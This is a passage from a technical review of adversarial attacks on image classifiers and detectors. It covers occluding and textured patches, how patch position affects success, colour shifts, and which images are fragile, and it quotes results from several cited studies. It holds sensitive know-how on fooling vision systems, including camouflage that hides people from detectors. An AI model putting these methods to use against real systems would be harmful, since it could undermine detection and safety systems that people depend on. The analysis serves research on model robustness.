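where p is the probability of the correct label, A is the covered area and σ sets the penalty for area. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the first term rises from −2.3 to −0.1. The agent therefore learns to make the correct label unlikely while covering as little as possible. A second version also chooses each rectangle's colour, which raises the number of choices from 12 to 21.

The table shows the results for ResNet-50, whose accuracy on the unaltered photographs was 72.8%. The last three rows are for textured patches instead of plain rectangles.

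| Attack | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Mean area | Chosen label reached in targeted attack | Mean area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, grey | 0.4% | 18.05% | 23.2% | 71.54% |
| Random walk, any colour | 0.2% | 16.88% | 24.8% | 69.63% |
| Learned, grey | 0.0% | 6.57% | not tested | not tested |
| Learned, any colour | 0.0% | 5.41% | 25.9% | 18.45% |
| Random walk, textured (4% each) | 1.1% | 5.42% | 99.8% | 10.89% |
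| Learned, textured (4% each) | 0.3% | 5.06% | 99.7% | 9.97% |
| Learned, textured (2% each) | 0.3% | 3.10% | 97.6% | 7.80% |

In the untargeted test, each method could use up to 10,000 queries per image. Even the weakest plain attack, a random walk with grey rectangles, succeeded over 99% of the time, and at most four of the 728 photographs that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly kept their labels. Learning reduced the area covered by almost two thirds. Choosing the colour as well reduced it by about another sixth, so the fill matters somewhat when the attacker can fit it to the image.

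The learned coloured rectangles covered about as much as one 52-pixel square. This doesn't show that a fixed 50-pixel square in the centre would fool ResNet-50 nearly every time, because the search chose the positions, shapes and colours of three rectangles separately for each photograph after thousands of tries, while a fixed square is tried only once. The areas are also averages, and the plain attacks had no upper limit on area, so some photographs may have needed much more cover than others.

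Another experiment by Yang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how a patch affects a model it was not fitted to. They used gradients to make patches that fool VGG19, then tested ResNet-50 on photographs with those patches added. The patches covered 8.95% of the image and lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 62.5%. ResNet-50 never gave the chosen label, so most of the drop probably came from general disruption. A plain square of that size might lower accuracy by a similar amount, or somewhat less if the patches' unfamiliar pattern added to the effect.

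### Why a plain shape rarely produces a chosen label

The learned coloured rectangles reached the chosen label on only 25.9% of images, although they covered 18.45% of the picture. The random walk did no better when it covered more than 70%. With that much covered, a person might not recognise the object either, so a wrong label is not much of a success for the attacker.

The scores explain the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks. The fox photograph scores 9.1 for "red fox" and 7.4 for "kit fox". Suppose it scores −2 for "teapot". A rectangle over the muzzle might lower "red fox" by 4 points and "kit fox" by 2, to 5.1 and 5.4. The label then becomes "kit fox", and an untargeted attack has succeeded. An attacker who wants "teapot" still has to close a gap of more than 7 points. Hiding more of the fox lowers the fox scores, but it doesn't add a handle or a spout, and other animals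 may then score higher than "teapot".

Black tiles can make ResNet-50 predict "maze" or "crossword puzzle", so Yang and colleagues' claim that plain patches only remove information is slightly too strong. But a flat colour with straight edges is evidence for only a few of the 1,000 classes. The quarter of targeted attacks that succeeded may have mainly targeted those classes, or classes that already scored well on the original photograph. A breakdown by target class and original score would show which.

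A textured patch can provide evidence for almost any class. Yang and colleagues built a dictionary of 30 textures for each ImageNet class. They used VGG19 to find the relevant part of each training photograph and to record which visual features occurred together, regardless of position. For a leopard, this keeps the look of the fur but discards the outline. They grouped similar records and generated one texture image from each group. During an attack, the agent chooses a texture of the target class, a piece of that texture and a place to put it. In the version that reached 97.6%, each patch covered 2% of the photograph, so the average total of 7.80% is about four patches.

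The textured attack differs from the plain one in both its patches and its search method, but the table shows that the textures account for nearly all of the improvement in success. With the random walk, switching from plain colours to textures raised the targeted success rate from 24.8% to 99.8% and reduced the covered area from about 70% to 11%. With textures, replacing the random walk with learning changed the success rate by only 0.1 points.

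In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) used gradients to optimise patches for Inception v3, a convolutional network with an input of 299 by 299 pixels. Each patch was 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the picture. They trained one patch for each of 14 target classes and placed it in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs, where it was unlikely to hide the main object. With pixel values limited to the normal range, the target became the top label in 74.1% of cases. The top label changed in 78.9% of cases, so nearly all the new labels were the target. Since the object usually stayed visible, hiding evidence can't explain most of these successes either.

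Some target classes were much easier than others. The "baseball" patch worked on almost every source class in the published results, while the "volcano" patch usually failed. Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes with a distinctive overall shape are harder to fit into a small patch than classes with distinctive local detail. Many successful patches contained fur, eyes or other recognisable features of the target.

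Karmon and colleagues also used gradients to compute which pixels would have to change to restore the original label. Many lay outside the patch, and in some pictures the patch hardly stood out. They take this as evidence that the network doesn't identify the patch as the main cause of the error. However, gradients measure the effect of small changes to the patched picture, not the effect of removing the whole patch, which could still restore the label.

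### Whether the pattern or the colour matters

If these patches work because of their texture, an attacker might be able to recolour them freely. Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, tested this with targeted patches of 70 by 70 pixels, about 9.8% of a 224 by 224 image. Shao optimised the patches on one ResNet-50, then used 1,000 photographs to measure their success against a separately trained ResNet-50. In one test, Shao added a constant to every value in the patch, and in another, blurred the patch slightly by averaging each pixel with its immediate neighbours. Some patches could use the full brightness scale, while others had to keep to a narrow part of it.

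| Change to patch | Brightness range 1.00 | Brightness range 0.35 | Brightness range 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 89.5% | 74.2% |
| Constant added | 90.8% | 87.9% | 75.3% |
| Blurred | 47.8% | 22.7% | 10.1% |

The constant changed the success rate by less than 2 points for all three patches, which is about what chance could produce with 1,000 photographs. The result for the full-range patch is weaker evidence, because Shao chose the constant to keep every value within the valid range, and a patch that already uses the whole range allows only a very small constant. The other two patches allowed larger constants and also kept working.

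Blurring does so much more harm because it can erase the differences between neighbouring pixels. If one-pixel stripes alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, adding 0.1 gives 0.3 and 0.9, which still differ by 0.6. A common blur gives half the weight to a pixel and a quarter to each of its two neighbours, so every stripe becomes 0.5 and the pattern disappears. Stripes ten pixels wide would lose only their sharp edges, so the larger features of a patch may explain why some attacks still succeeded after blurring.

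The same reasoning applies to the filters in a convolutional network. A filter multiplies the pixel values p in a small window by weights w and adds them up. If every value rises by δ, the result is

Σ w·p + δ × Σ w.

In a filter that detects edges, the positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so Σ w is close to zero and the constant has little effect. Other filters respond to the overall colour, but Shao's results suggest that these patches depend less on those filters.

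Random colour errors, such as those from a printer, alter the pattern itself. Shao added random noise of up to 20% of each value. The success rate of the full-range patch fell only from 89.4% to 83.3%, but that of the narrowest patch fell from 74.2% to 27.3%. The method pulls the narrow patches towards white, where 20% of a value is nearly as large as their whole range of 0.24, so the noise could hide most of their contrast.

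*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) seems to reach the opposite result. It studies patterns that hide people from object detectors, which are networks that find and outline objects in a picture. Each pattern starts with 256 points, each with a colour from a fixed camouflage palette. Every pixel takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces a mosaic of angular patches. Gradient-based optimisation moves the points but does not change the palette.

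The optimised mosaics lowered the average precision of the YOLOv10b detector to between 0.26 and 0.29 when computer-generated people wore them as clothes. This score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the detector finds and outlines people more accurately. With random mosaics in the same palettes, the score was between 0.59 and 0.70. When the researchers replaced the whole palette but kept the shapes, the optimised mosaics worked about as poorly as the random ones. Changing one colour in one of the mosaics weakened the attack less, raising the score by up to about 0.17, and some changes of hue made the pattern more effective.

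The two findings are compatible. A constant shift keeps every difference between neighbouring pixels, while a new palette can change all of them. A light area beside a dark one may become the darker one, or the two may become nearly the same shade. The network receives these contrasts as well as the outlines, so exchanging the palette changes the pattern it receives. The detector and the goal of hiding a person may also have contributed to the difference between the findings. A closer comparison would apply a constant shift and a palette exchange to the same patch on the same classifier, with both changes equally large in Euclidean distance.

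## How the layout of the image decides whether a square works

A black square of 50 by 50 pixels in the middle of a 224 by 224 photograph covers 5% of the picture, but how much of the object it hides depends on the object's size and position. The table shows how much of the object is hidden in three layouts, treating each object as a square to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Layout | Object | Share of object hidden | Share of black square on the object |
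|---|---|---|---|
| Small object in the centre | 60 × 60 pixels, centred | 69% | 100% |
| Large object filling the frame | 200 × 200 pixels, centred | 6% | 100% |
| Object off to one side | 80 × 80 pixels, centred 52 pixels left of the middle | 10% | 26% |

If the object in the last row were 13 pixels further left, the black square would cover only background. The label could then change only if that background had supported the original label or if the network responded to the square itself.

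### The part that identifies the class

The share of the object that a square hides only roughly predicts whether the label will change, because the label depends on the margin between two scores. In the fox photograph, "red fox" scores 9.1 and "kit fox" scores 7.4. A square over the flank might lower both scores by 2, since both animals have fur, and the margin would stay at 1.7. To change the label, the square has to hide something that supports the correct class more than it supports the highest-scoring wrong class.

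A classifier can mislabel a large object when a square hides 6% of it, if those pixels show the one feature that distinguishes the object. The open bed of a pickup truck might be such a feature. A zebra that fills the frame is harder to attack because its stripes are still visible outside the square.

When a square covers a small object in the centre of an image, the predicted label depends largely on the background. If the square hides a hockey puck, the classifier may still predict "puck" from the ice rink around it, because photographs of pucks usually show a rink. If it hides a coffee mug on a desk, the classifier may instead predict the keyboard beside the mug, since ImageNet also has a class for computer keyboards.

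Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, tested whether a textured patch works better when it covers the part of the image that identifies the object. They optimised patches for 100 target classes on a ResNet-50, placing them at random positions. They then put each patch on new photographs where the correct class's score was most sensitive to the pixels, where it was least sensitive, or at random. For the 15 target classes in the middle of the ranking, the patch produced its target label 90% of the time at the most sensitive spot, 84% at a random one and 77% at the least sensitive. For the 15 weakest classes, the rates were 43%, 35% and 24%.

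Fendley and colleagues call the gain from placing a patch on a sensitive spot slight and not statistically significant. For the weakest classes, the 8-point gain over a random position could be chance, because success varied widely between classes. The 19-point gap between the most and least sensitive spots is probably real, since it is nearly four times its standard error. Position also mattered more for the weak patches than for the middling ones. It may matter even more for a plain square, because a plain square has no pattern to push the network towards a class.

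Their patches optimised at the least sensitive spots worked best at such spots. For the middle group, the figures were 89% there and 73% at the most sensitive spots. This result does not carry over to plain black squares, because optimisation adapts a patch's texture to its location and a black square has no texture to adapt.

### Networks that favour the centre

Some networks also respond more strongly to the middle of the picture, whatever is there. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) divided each photograph into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and used gradients to optimise a patch for a single tile. Averaged over positions, these patches fooled a ResNet-50 on 30.6% of images and DeiT-small, a vision transformer of similar size, on 61.5%. Patches near the centre worked best on the ResNets, while position made little difference on the transformers.

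Since ImageNet photographs usually have the object in the middle, Gu and colleagues repeated the test on photographs whose main object was in a corner. The ResNet's weak area stayed in the centre. They suggest this is because central pixels affect more of the network's units. A 3×3 filter centred on each pixel in turn covers an interior pixel nine times but a corner pixel only four times, and the difference builds up over many layers.

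If this explanation is right, a central square has an advantage on a convolutional network even when the object is off to one side. On a vision transformer, the effect of a plain square should depend more on what it hides. Both predictions are uncertain, because patches tuned with gradients exploit the network in ways that a flat colour can't. When the same researchers applied ordinary damage such as noise or blur to 32 random tiles, about 16% of the picture, they fooled the ResNet-50 on only 3.7% of images. A black square would probably fool it more often, because noise and blur leave some of the content visible.

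### PatchMap

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) is the most detailed study of position. It introduced PatchMap, a dataset of a standard ResNet-50's predictions on ImageNet validation photographs with a textured patch added. The patches have sides of 50, 25 or 10 pixels. Their candidate centres are spaced two pixels apart on a grid of 112 × 112 = 12,544 points. For each point where the patch fits inside the frame, PatchMap gives the network's label and confidence.

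The ten patches come from *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022). Each has a target class, such as "plate", "banana" or "electric guitar". Pintor and colleagues used gradients to optimise the patches against three older networks at once (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), while rotating them slightly and shifting them by up to 68 pixels from the centre. In PatchMap, any wrong label counts as a success, not just the target.

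The table shows the percentage of ResNet-50's correctly classified images that it misclassified once the patch was added. The last column counts an image if at least one position worked. The other columns give the success rates of three rules for choosing a position.

| Patch | Side (pixels) | Random position | Preset position | Segmentation rule | Some position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 | 39 | 32 | 46 | 84 |
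| Electric guitar | 50 | 32 | 27 | 36 | 94 |
| Typewriter keyboard | 50 | 33 | 28 | 37 | not given |
| Plate | 25 | 19 | 15 | 21 | 79 |
| Electric guitar | 25 | 19 | 16 | 22 | 82 |
| Typewriter keyboard | 25 | 18 | 15 | 20 | not given |
| Plate | 10 | not given | not given | not given | 69 |
| Electric guitar | 10 | not given | not given | not given | 71 |

The random rate is the share of positions that work, averaged over all the images. Dividing it by the last column, the share of images with at least one working position, gives the average share of positions that work on those images. This is about 39 / 84 = 46% for the 50-pixel plate patch and 32 / 94 = 34% for the guitar patch. The plate patch is the better choice for an attacker with one try (39% against 32%), and the guitar patch is better for one who can search (94% against 84%). The learned plain rectangles that fooled ResNet-50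 almost every time also depended on a search, over thousands of tries per image.

Kimhi and colleagues also measured how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell at the worst position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop for the plate patch was 0.62 at 50 pixels, 0.60 at 25 and 0.45 at 10. Shrinking the patch from 50 to 25 pixels, which quarters its area, barely changed the drop at the worst position but halved the success rate at a random one, so the smaller patch depended more on where it was placed.

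### Problems in PatchMap's figures

Several numbers in the PatchMap paper are inconsistent. PatchMap gives the area of a 10×10-pixel patch as about 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%. A patch covering 2% would have sides of about 32 pixels.

A bigger problem is that the reported number of forward passes, or runs of the network, is too small for the full grid. The 50-pixel patch fits inside the frame at about 7,700 grid positions, the 25-pixel patch at 10,000 and the 10-pixel patch at 11,700. Testing ten patches of each size on 50,000 photographs would therefore take nearly 15 billion runs. The paper reports 110 million in one place and 150 million in another. At 110 million, the full grid would cover only about 370 photographs.

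The file sizes also suggest a smaller sweep. The paper describes 1.5 million files that take up about 1.5 gigabytes, or about one kilobyte each. A file with a label and a confidence for every grid point would need about 75 kilobytes before compression, and compression is unlikely to shrink it to one.

If the sweep did cover about 370 photographs, ResNet-50 would have classified roughly 280 of them correctly, and the percentages in the last column would be uncertain by about 5 points either way. The difference between 69% and 71% would then be within the margin of error, but the drop from 84% to 69% would still be too large to dismiss as chance.

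The 10-pixel results are also surprisingly high compared with those of Gu and colleagues, who tuned each patch to its image and position. Their patches were more than twice as large in area and fooled their ResNet-50 on 30.6% of images. The patches in PatchMap are shrunken copies of a pattern made for other networks, yet about 70% of images had a weak spot. Trying thousands of positions explains part of the difference. The choice of photographs may also contribute, since Gu and colleagues used only those that two networks both classified correctly. The 70% figure still needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

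### Choosing a position from a segmentation map

The segmentation rule in the table chooses a position without running the classifier. It uses DeepLab-v3+, a network that assigns every pixel to an object type or to the background, and it works in three steps:

1. For each pixel, compute S = 1 − the probability that the pixel is background.
2. Slide a window the size of the patch over the image and add up S inside it.
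3. Put the patch where the sum is largest.

Suppose S is 0.9 on a bird and 0.05 elsewhere. A 50×50-pixel window entirely on the bird has a sum of 2,500 × 0.9 = 2,250. A window with 60% of its area on the bird has a sum of 2,500 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 1,400, so the rule selects the first window.

With the 50-pixel plate patch on ResNet-50, this rule succeeded on 46% of images, against 39% for random positions and 32% for preset ones. The preset result is odd because the paper describes it as the best of four fixed offsets from the centre, and four tries per image should usually beat one random try. The best offset was probably chosen once for the whole collection and then used on every image, but it still did worse than random placement.

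The paper claims that the segmentation rule gains 8 to 13 points over random placement and preset positions. Its results for five networks, three patches and two sizes show gains over random placement of 2 to 7 points, with an average of 4, all below the claimed range. The gains over preset positions are 4 to 17 points. They average 13 for the 50-pixel plate patch on the four networks without adversarial training, which matches the top of the claimed range.

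The rule closes only a small part of the gap between random placement and the best position, a gap of 45 points for the plate patch. One reason is that the rule selects a single position, while the best position is found by trying thousands. Another is that it targets the object as a whole rather than the part that identifies it. On a large object, many positions have nearly the same sum, so the sum doesn't distinguish a fox's face from its flank. In Kimhi and colleagues' examples, most of the worst positions lie on the object, but much of the object is not especially sensitive.

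The rule can also select the wrong object. The segmentation network, DeepLab-v3+, was trained on PASCAL VOC, which has only 20 object types. These include people, birds, cars and sofas, but not fruit, fish or musical instruments. In a photograph of someone holding up a fish, the network might mark the person and treat the fish as background. A network trained on more kinds of object could make the rule more effective.

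### Choosing a position from an attention map

Attackers have also chosen positions by searching or by using the classifier's gradients. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, adjusted a patch's position while optimising its pattern. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, used Grad-CAM, a method that computes which regions of a picture most support a given class. They trained a network to generate realistic patches for a target class, then compared placing them at the peak of the Grad-CAM map, at the centre and at a random position. The table gives the success rate at each position, in per cent, for patches of 32 by 32 pixels on ImageNet.

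| Network | Centre | Random | Grad-CAM peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 97.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5 | 29.5 | 99.7 |
| Swin-B/16 | 67.8 | 6.7 | 99.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.7 | 2.7 | 98.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 65.9 | 22.3 | 95.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.0 | 22.3 | 33.4 |

The Grad-CAM peak was the best position on five of the six networks, but on ViT-B/32 the centre was far better. The gaps between positions are much larger than any in PatchMap, and there are good reasons to doubt them. An appendix repeats the comparison for what appears to be ViT-B/16 with 64-pixel patches. The main results for that case are 79.89% for the centre and 87.91% for random placement, while the appendix gives 99.89% and 97.91%. These numbers differ only in their first digit, so at least one of the tables probably contains misprints. The Grad-CAM figure is 99.99% in both, so choosing the peak over the centre gained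 about 20 points if the main table is right, but only 0.1 points if the appendix is right. The paper also defines success inconsistently, as reaching the target label in one place and as producing any wrong label in another.

Even if the numbers are right, they are weak evidence about hiding the object. Kazoom and colleagues computed the map for the target class, so its peak marks the region that most resembles the target, which needn't be on the original object. A plain square isn't meant to resemble a target class, so an attacker using one would need the map for the correct class, whose peak marks the evidence worth hiding.

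Their results on traffic signs are more relevant to the question. In all six combinations of network and patch size, a patch at the centre worked better than one at a random position, for example 41.5% against 1.3% for ViT-B/16 with a 32-pixel patch. A sign nearly fills each picture, so most random positions are also on the sign, but the centre usually holds the number or symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. This fits the idea that the identifying part matters more than the object as a whole, although the patches' patterns may also have contributed.

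The position of a square also affects how noticeable it is, which matters to an attacker who wants to avoid notice. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that selects positions based on both how vulnerable a place is and how visible a patch would be there. It tends to select areas with a lot of variation, which can hide the pattern. A plain square blends in best on a flat surface of its own colour, but it has almost no effect there.

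### Patches that work away from the object

A textured patch can work without touching the object. Karmon and colleagues showed this with small patches in the corner of each photograph. They also moved patches across 100 photographs in steps of two pixels. Averaged over 14 target classes, the network no longer predicted the original label at 97% of positions. That is not a realistic success rate, because the patches in this second test had pixel values outside the valid range, which no ordinary image file can contain. But the test does show that position can be almost irrelevant if the pattern is strong enough.

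A black square in the same corner would leave the object fully visible and add little evidence for another class. It could still change the label of an image whose top two class scores are close, but the results for textured patches in the corner can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

Plain and textured squares also differ in how precisely the attacker has to place them. Karmon and colleagues found that a patch optimised for one image and position failed when they moved it by a single pixel. To get a patch that worked elsewhere, they had to vary the image and position during optimisation. Moving a 50-pixel black square sideways by one pixel leaves 98% of the covered area unchanged. The positions where a plain square works should therefore mostly form broad areas, which an attacker could find with a coarse grid. A grid with 10-pixel steps has 18 × 18 = 324 positions, compared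 with 30,625 for one-pixel steps.

### How much of PatchMap applies to plain squares

PatchMap contains no plain squares, and its patches both hide part of the image and add a pattern. A black or grey square should hide the image in much the same way, so the positions on the object where the patches are most effective are reasonable places to try one. The success rates are unlikely to carry over to plain squares, and so are the weak spots away from the object, where patches probably mislead the classifier mainly through their pattern.

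Pintor and colleagues' patches lowered accuracy on three adversarially trained networks about as much as on ordinary networks that had not been used to optimise the patches. However, they almost never made those three networks output the target label. Much of the lost accuracy there may therefore have come from general disruption, which a plain square also causes, rather than from the patches' pattern.

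Weak results near the border are hard to interpret for either kind of square. A square may fail there because it is farther from the object or because the network responds less to pixels near the edge. A textured patch may also fail because it was not optimised for that position. During optimisation, its centre was always at least 44 pixels from the edge, whereas the centre of a 50-pixel patch that touches the edge is only 25 pixels away.

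Testing plain black and grey squares on the same photographs and grid positions as the textured patches would separate the effect of the pattern from the effects of hiding the object and generally disrupting the image. Hiding and disruption are enough to explain the error where plain squares do as much harm as textured patches, but the pattern is responsible where only the textured patches succeed. Sorting the positions by how much of the object they cover, separately for small, large and off-centre objects, would then show how far a plain square's success depends on the object's size and position.

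## Images that are fragile under many attacks

A photograph of a fox may lose its label after a hue shift because the network relied on the orange fur. It may also lose it because "red fox" scored barely higher than "kit fox" to begin with, and then a black square or a little noise might have changed the label too. The linear approximation separates these causes. Write |g| for the Euclidean length of the margin's gradient, |D| for the length of the change, and a for the alignment between them, which is 1 when the change points in the direction that lowers the margin fastest and 0 when it has no first-order effect. The label flips when

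|D| × a > M / |g|.

The right-hand side is roughly the distance from the image to the nearest wrong label and is the same for every attack on that network. The left-hand side depends on the attack and on the image's colours or layout.

The two sides are not independent, because a hazy photograph or a tiny object can also lower the original margin. An image's colour and layout may therefore make it fragile under every attack, not just the attacks that target them.

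### Why a confident prediction can be fragile

The clean margin, the margin on the unaltered image, is the easiest predictor of fragility to compute, since it takes only one query to a network that reveals its scores. But it leaves out the gradient length |g|. Suppose one image has a margin of 6 and a gradient length of 4, and another has a margin of 2 and a gradient length of 0.5. With a single strong rival class, the network gives the correct label a probability of 99.8% on the first image and 88% on the second. The estimated distances to a wrong label are 6 / 4 = 1.5 and 2 / 0.5 = 4, so the first prediction is easier to overturn even though the network is more confident in it.

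How often this happens depends on the network. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared the clean margin with the L∞ distance to the nearest wrong label for 32 adversarially trained networks, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They estimated the distance with a gradient-based attack that searches for the closest mislabelled image. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of image pairs that both quantities put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

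For 30 of the networks, tau was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the margin put 84% to 93% of pairs in the right order. For the other two, tau was 0.28 and 0.43, which means 64% and 72% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. One of these two was the most accurate CIFAR-10 network in the comparison and among the most resistant to attack, so an accurate and resistant network can still have uninformative margins. Ngnawé and colleagues then trained a small extra network to predict the distance using each network's internal representation of the image, which raised tau to 0.57 and 0.62. The representations evidently contained information about an image's fragility that was missing from the margins.

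Confidence seems to be a worse stand-in for distance in ordinary networks. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) trained small detectors on the internal representations of three ordinary networks to predict which CIFAR images would be classified differently after a tiny change. On a fourth network, the detectors identified such images better than low confidence did, and Raina and Gales conclude that confidence is an inadequate stand-in for distance. Adversarial training may explain the difference from the previous study, since it could make gradient lengths more similar across images, but neither paper tests this.

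Dividing by the slope should therefore help, and a study of object detectors supports this. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, tried to predict how many steps an attack would need to make a detector miss a person in a street scene. Their score adds a curvature term κ, which measures how the slope changes along the steepest direction:

distance ≈ 2M / (|g| + √(|g|² − 2κM)).

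When κ = 0, the distance is M / |g|, which is 4.0 for the image with a margin of 2 and a gradient length of 0.5. It becomes 5.5 if the slope flattens out (κ = 0.05) and 3.4 if it steepens (κ = −0.05).

Over two collections of photographs, the rank correlation between this score and the number of PGD steps was 0.975 and 0.922. Part of this correlation is by construction, because the score estimates the distance along the steepest direction and PGD moves in nearly that direction in small steps. For TOG, a gradient-based attack with a different objective, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.701. Xu and colleagues also found that, of the fifth of images that took PGD the most steps, 71% in one collection and 80% in the other were also in the hardest fifth for TOG, compared with 20% by chance. Both attacks follow gradients, however, so the overlap is little evidence about attacks that don't.

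### The source-image study

Researchers often test an attack on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and assume that the choice of photographs doesn't matter. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this assumption on 19,025 photographs, 38% of the ImageNet validation set, that seven networks all classified correctly. For each photograph, they attacked one network and tested whether the altered image also fooled the other six. They tried up to five random wrong classes as targets, running each attack for 50 steps and allowing each pixel value to change by up to 38/255. Because they checked the other networks after every step, a success means that at least one of up to 250 candidate images fooled the network being tested.

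The study ranked the photographs by Q, the second-highest probability divided by the highest. For a correctly classified image, the softmax makes Q equal to e^−M, where M is the clean margin. The fox, with a margin of 1.7, has a Q of 0.18. Ranking by Q is therefore the same as ranking by clean margin, so the study also tests the margin as a predictor. The table gives the average percentage of PGD images that transferred.

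| Network attacked → network tested | All 19,025 images | Tenth with the widest margins | Tenth with the thinnest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 67.2 | 52.6 | 86.0 |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 44.7 | 27.5 | 72.8 |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 47.8 | 5.6 | 94.0 |
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 34.2 | 1.7 | 88.2 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 33.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 29.4 | 7.4 | 69.2 |
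| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 27.7 | 5.4 | 73.2 |

The first row, for two vision transformers of different sizes, has the smallest gap of the seven. PGD images transfer so well between these two models that even photographs with wide margins are often misclassified. From ViT-L to AlexNet, the same attack almost never works on the wide-margin tenth but nearly always works on the thin-margin tenth. Stronger attacks also leave a smaller gap, because they work on most images in both groups. MI-FGSM, a version of repeated FGSM that carries momentum from step to step, transferred from ViT-L to ViT-B for 78.4% of the wide-margin tenth and 91.2% of the thin-margin tenth.

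Comparing extreme tenths exaggerates how much the margin matters. Over all the photographs, Q had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of network pairs, out of 42, between which a photograph's PGD version transferred. A straight-line fit on Q would account for about a third of the variation in that number (0.58² = 0.34). For MI-FGSM, the correlation was 0.42, which would account for 18% of the variation. Differences in slope and alignment account for some of the rest, as does the random choice of target class. The study probably also understates the range of margins, because it excluded any photograph that even AlexNet got wrong.

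Ozbulak and colleagues warn that transfer rates can differ by up to 12.5 percentage points between two random samples of 1,000 photographs. That is the gap between the highest and lowest rates across 10,000 samples. If the true rate is 67%, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.5 points, so two typical samples would rarely differ by more than 4. The warning matters more for samples that aren't random, such as photographs chosen for high confidence.

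Many of the wrong labels were similar to the correct one, such as another brown dog breed, so an image's fragility depends partly on the list of classes. A clear photograph of a terrier may have a small margin only because the list includes several similar terrier breeds.

### Scoring an image without the classifier

Since margins and gradients require access to a classifier, Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, looked for a score that uses only the photograph. They had noticed that attacks succeeded more often when the object was small or had little texture. Object texture intensity, or OTI, combines the two:

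OTI = (1 / N) × sum of |texture| over the object's pixels and channels,

where N is the number of values in the whole image. A low OTI means that the image should be easy to attack. The calculation has four steps:

1. A separate network marks the pixels of the most prominent object.
2. The Sobel operator, a standard edge filter, measures the texture at every pixel. To find vertical edges, it multiplies the three neighbours on the left by −1, −2 and −1 and the three on the right by 1, 2 and 1, then adds the results. An edge between values of 0.2 and 0.6 gives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and a flat surface gives 0.
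3. The program sets the texture outside the object to zero.
4. It adds up the absolute values that remain and divides by N.

The score is the object's share of the image multiplied by the object's average texture. An object that fills 40% of the frame with an average texture of 0.5 scores 0.20. If it fills 10%, it scores 0.05, and if it fills 40% but has a texture of 0.1, it scores 0.04. Liang and colleagues call the measure model-free. It doesn't use the classifier, but on ImageNet step 1 still needs a trained network.

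They ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by OTI, then attacked the lowest tenth and a random selection for comparison. They altered the images using gradients from a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/16, with a limit of 10/255, and tested them on eight other networks. The attacks succeeded 13.39 percentage points more often on the lowest tenth than on the random selection. The difference was 12.24 points against adversarially trained networks and 6.79 points for targeted attacks with a limit of 16/255. Object size alone generally predicted vulnerability better than the texture of the whole image did, and the two combined predicted it better than either alone. The paper reports no correlation between OTI and success on single images, so OTI can't be compared directly with Q as a predictor.

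The 13-point gain may also include errors the networks made without any attack. The paper's formula counts every wrong label after the attack, and photographs of small, faint objects are probably harder to classify. Suppose a network mislabels 20% of random photographs and 35% of low-OTI ones, and an attack fools it on 60% of the correctly classified images in both groups. The formula then gives 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68% for the random photographs and 35 + 0.6 × 65 = 74% for the low-OTI ones, a gain of 6 points although the attack worked equally well on both.

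Liang and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that attacks add fine detail, which strongly textured images should withstand better. Comparing different photographs can't establish this, because photographs of large, sharply textured objects may simply be clearer. Adding texture to the same photograph would be a better test. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) applies this idea by sharpening photographs before any attack, aiming to make them more resistant.

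### From gradient-based attacks to colours and squares

Both studies tested mainly gradient-based attacks that can change every pixel separately, and neither tried hue shifts, channel mixing or plain squares. Two attacks in the OTI paper use queries instead of gradients, and they needed smaller changes on low-OTI images. But these attacks also change pixels separately, so their results show only that the pattern doesn't depend on gradients.

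In the source-image study, Ozbulak and colleagues also altered each photograph with random noise, redrawn several times, and with uniform brightness shifts of up to 38 levels out of 255, up or down. At least one of these changes fooled at least one of the seven networks on 9,615 of the 19,025 photographs. PGD images made from those 9,615 transferred between networks far more often than images made from the rest. Some fragility is therefore common to simple and gradient-based attacks.

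A brightness shift is a mild colour-channel change. It adds the same amount to red, green and blue, which preserves hue except where values clip, so it doesn't test whether a network relies on an object's colour. The 50% figure combines dozens of tries, two kinds of noise and seven networks, so it can't be compared with the success rate of one random colour change on one network.

An image's clean margin probably matters less when the colour change is stronger. If a hue rotation lowers the margin by 10 on a photograph of an orange and by 0.5 on one of a zebra, the classifier will get the orange wrong and the zebra right, whether their clean margins were 3 or 5. For such strong changes, an image's colours should predict the outcome better than its general fragility does. For mild changes, general fragility may well be the better predictor.

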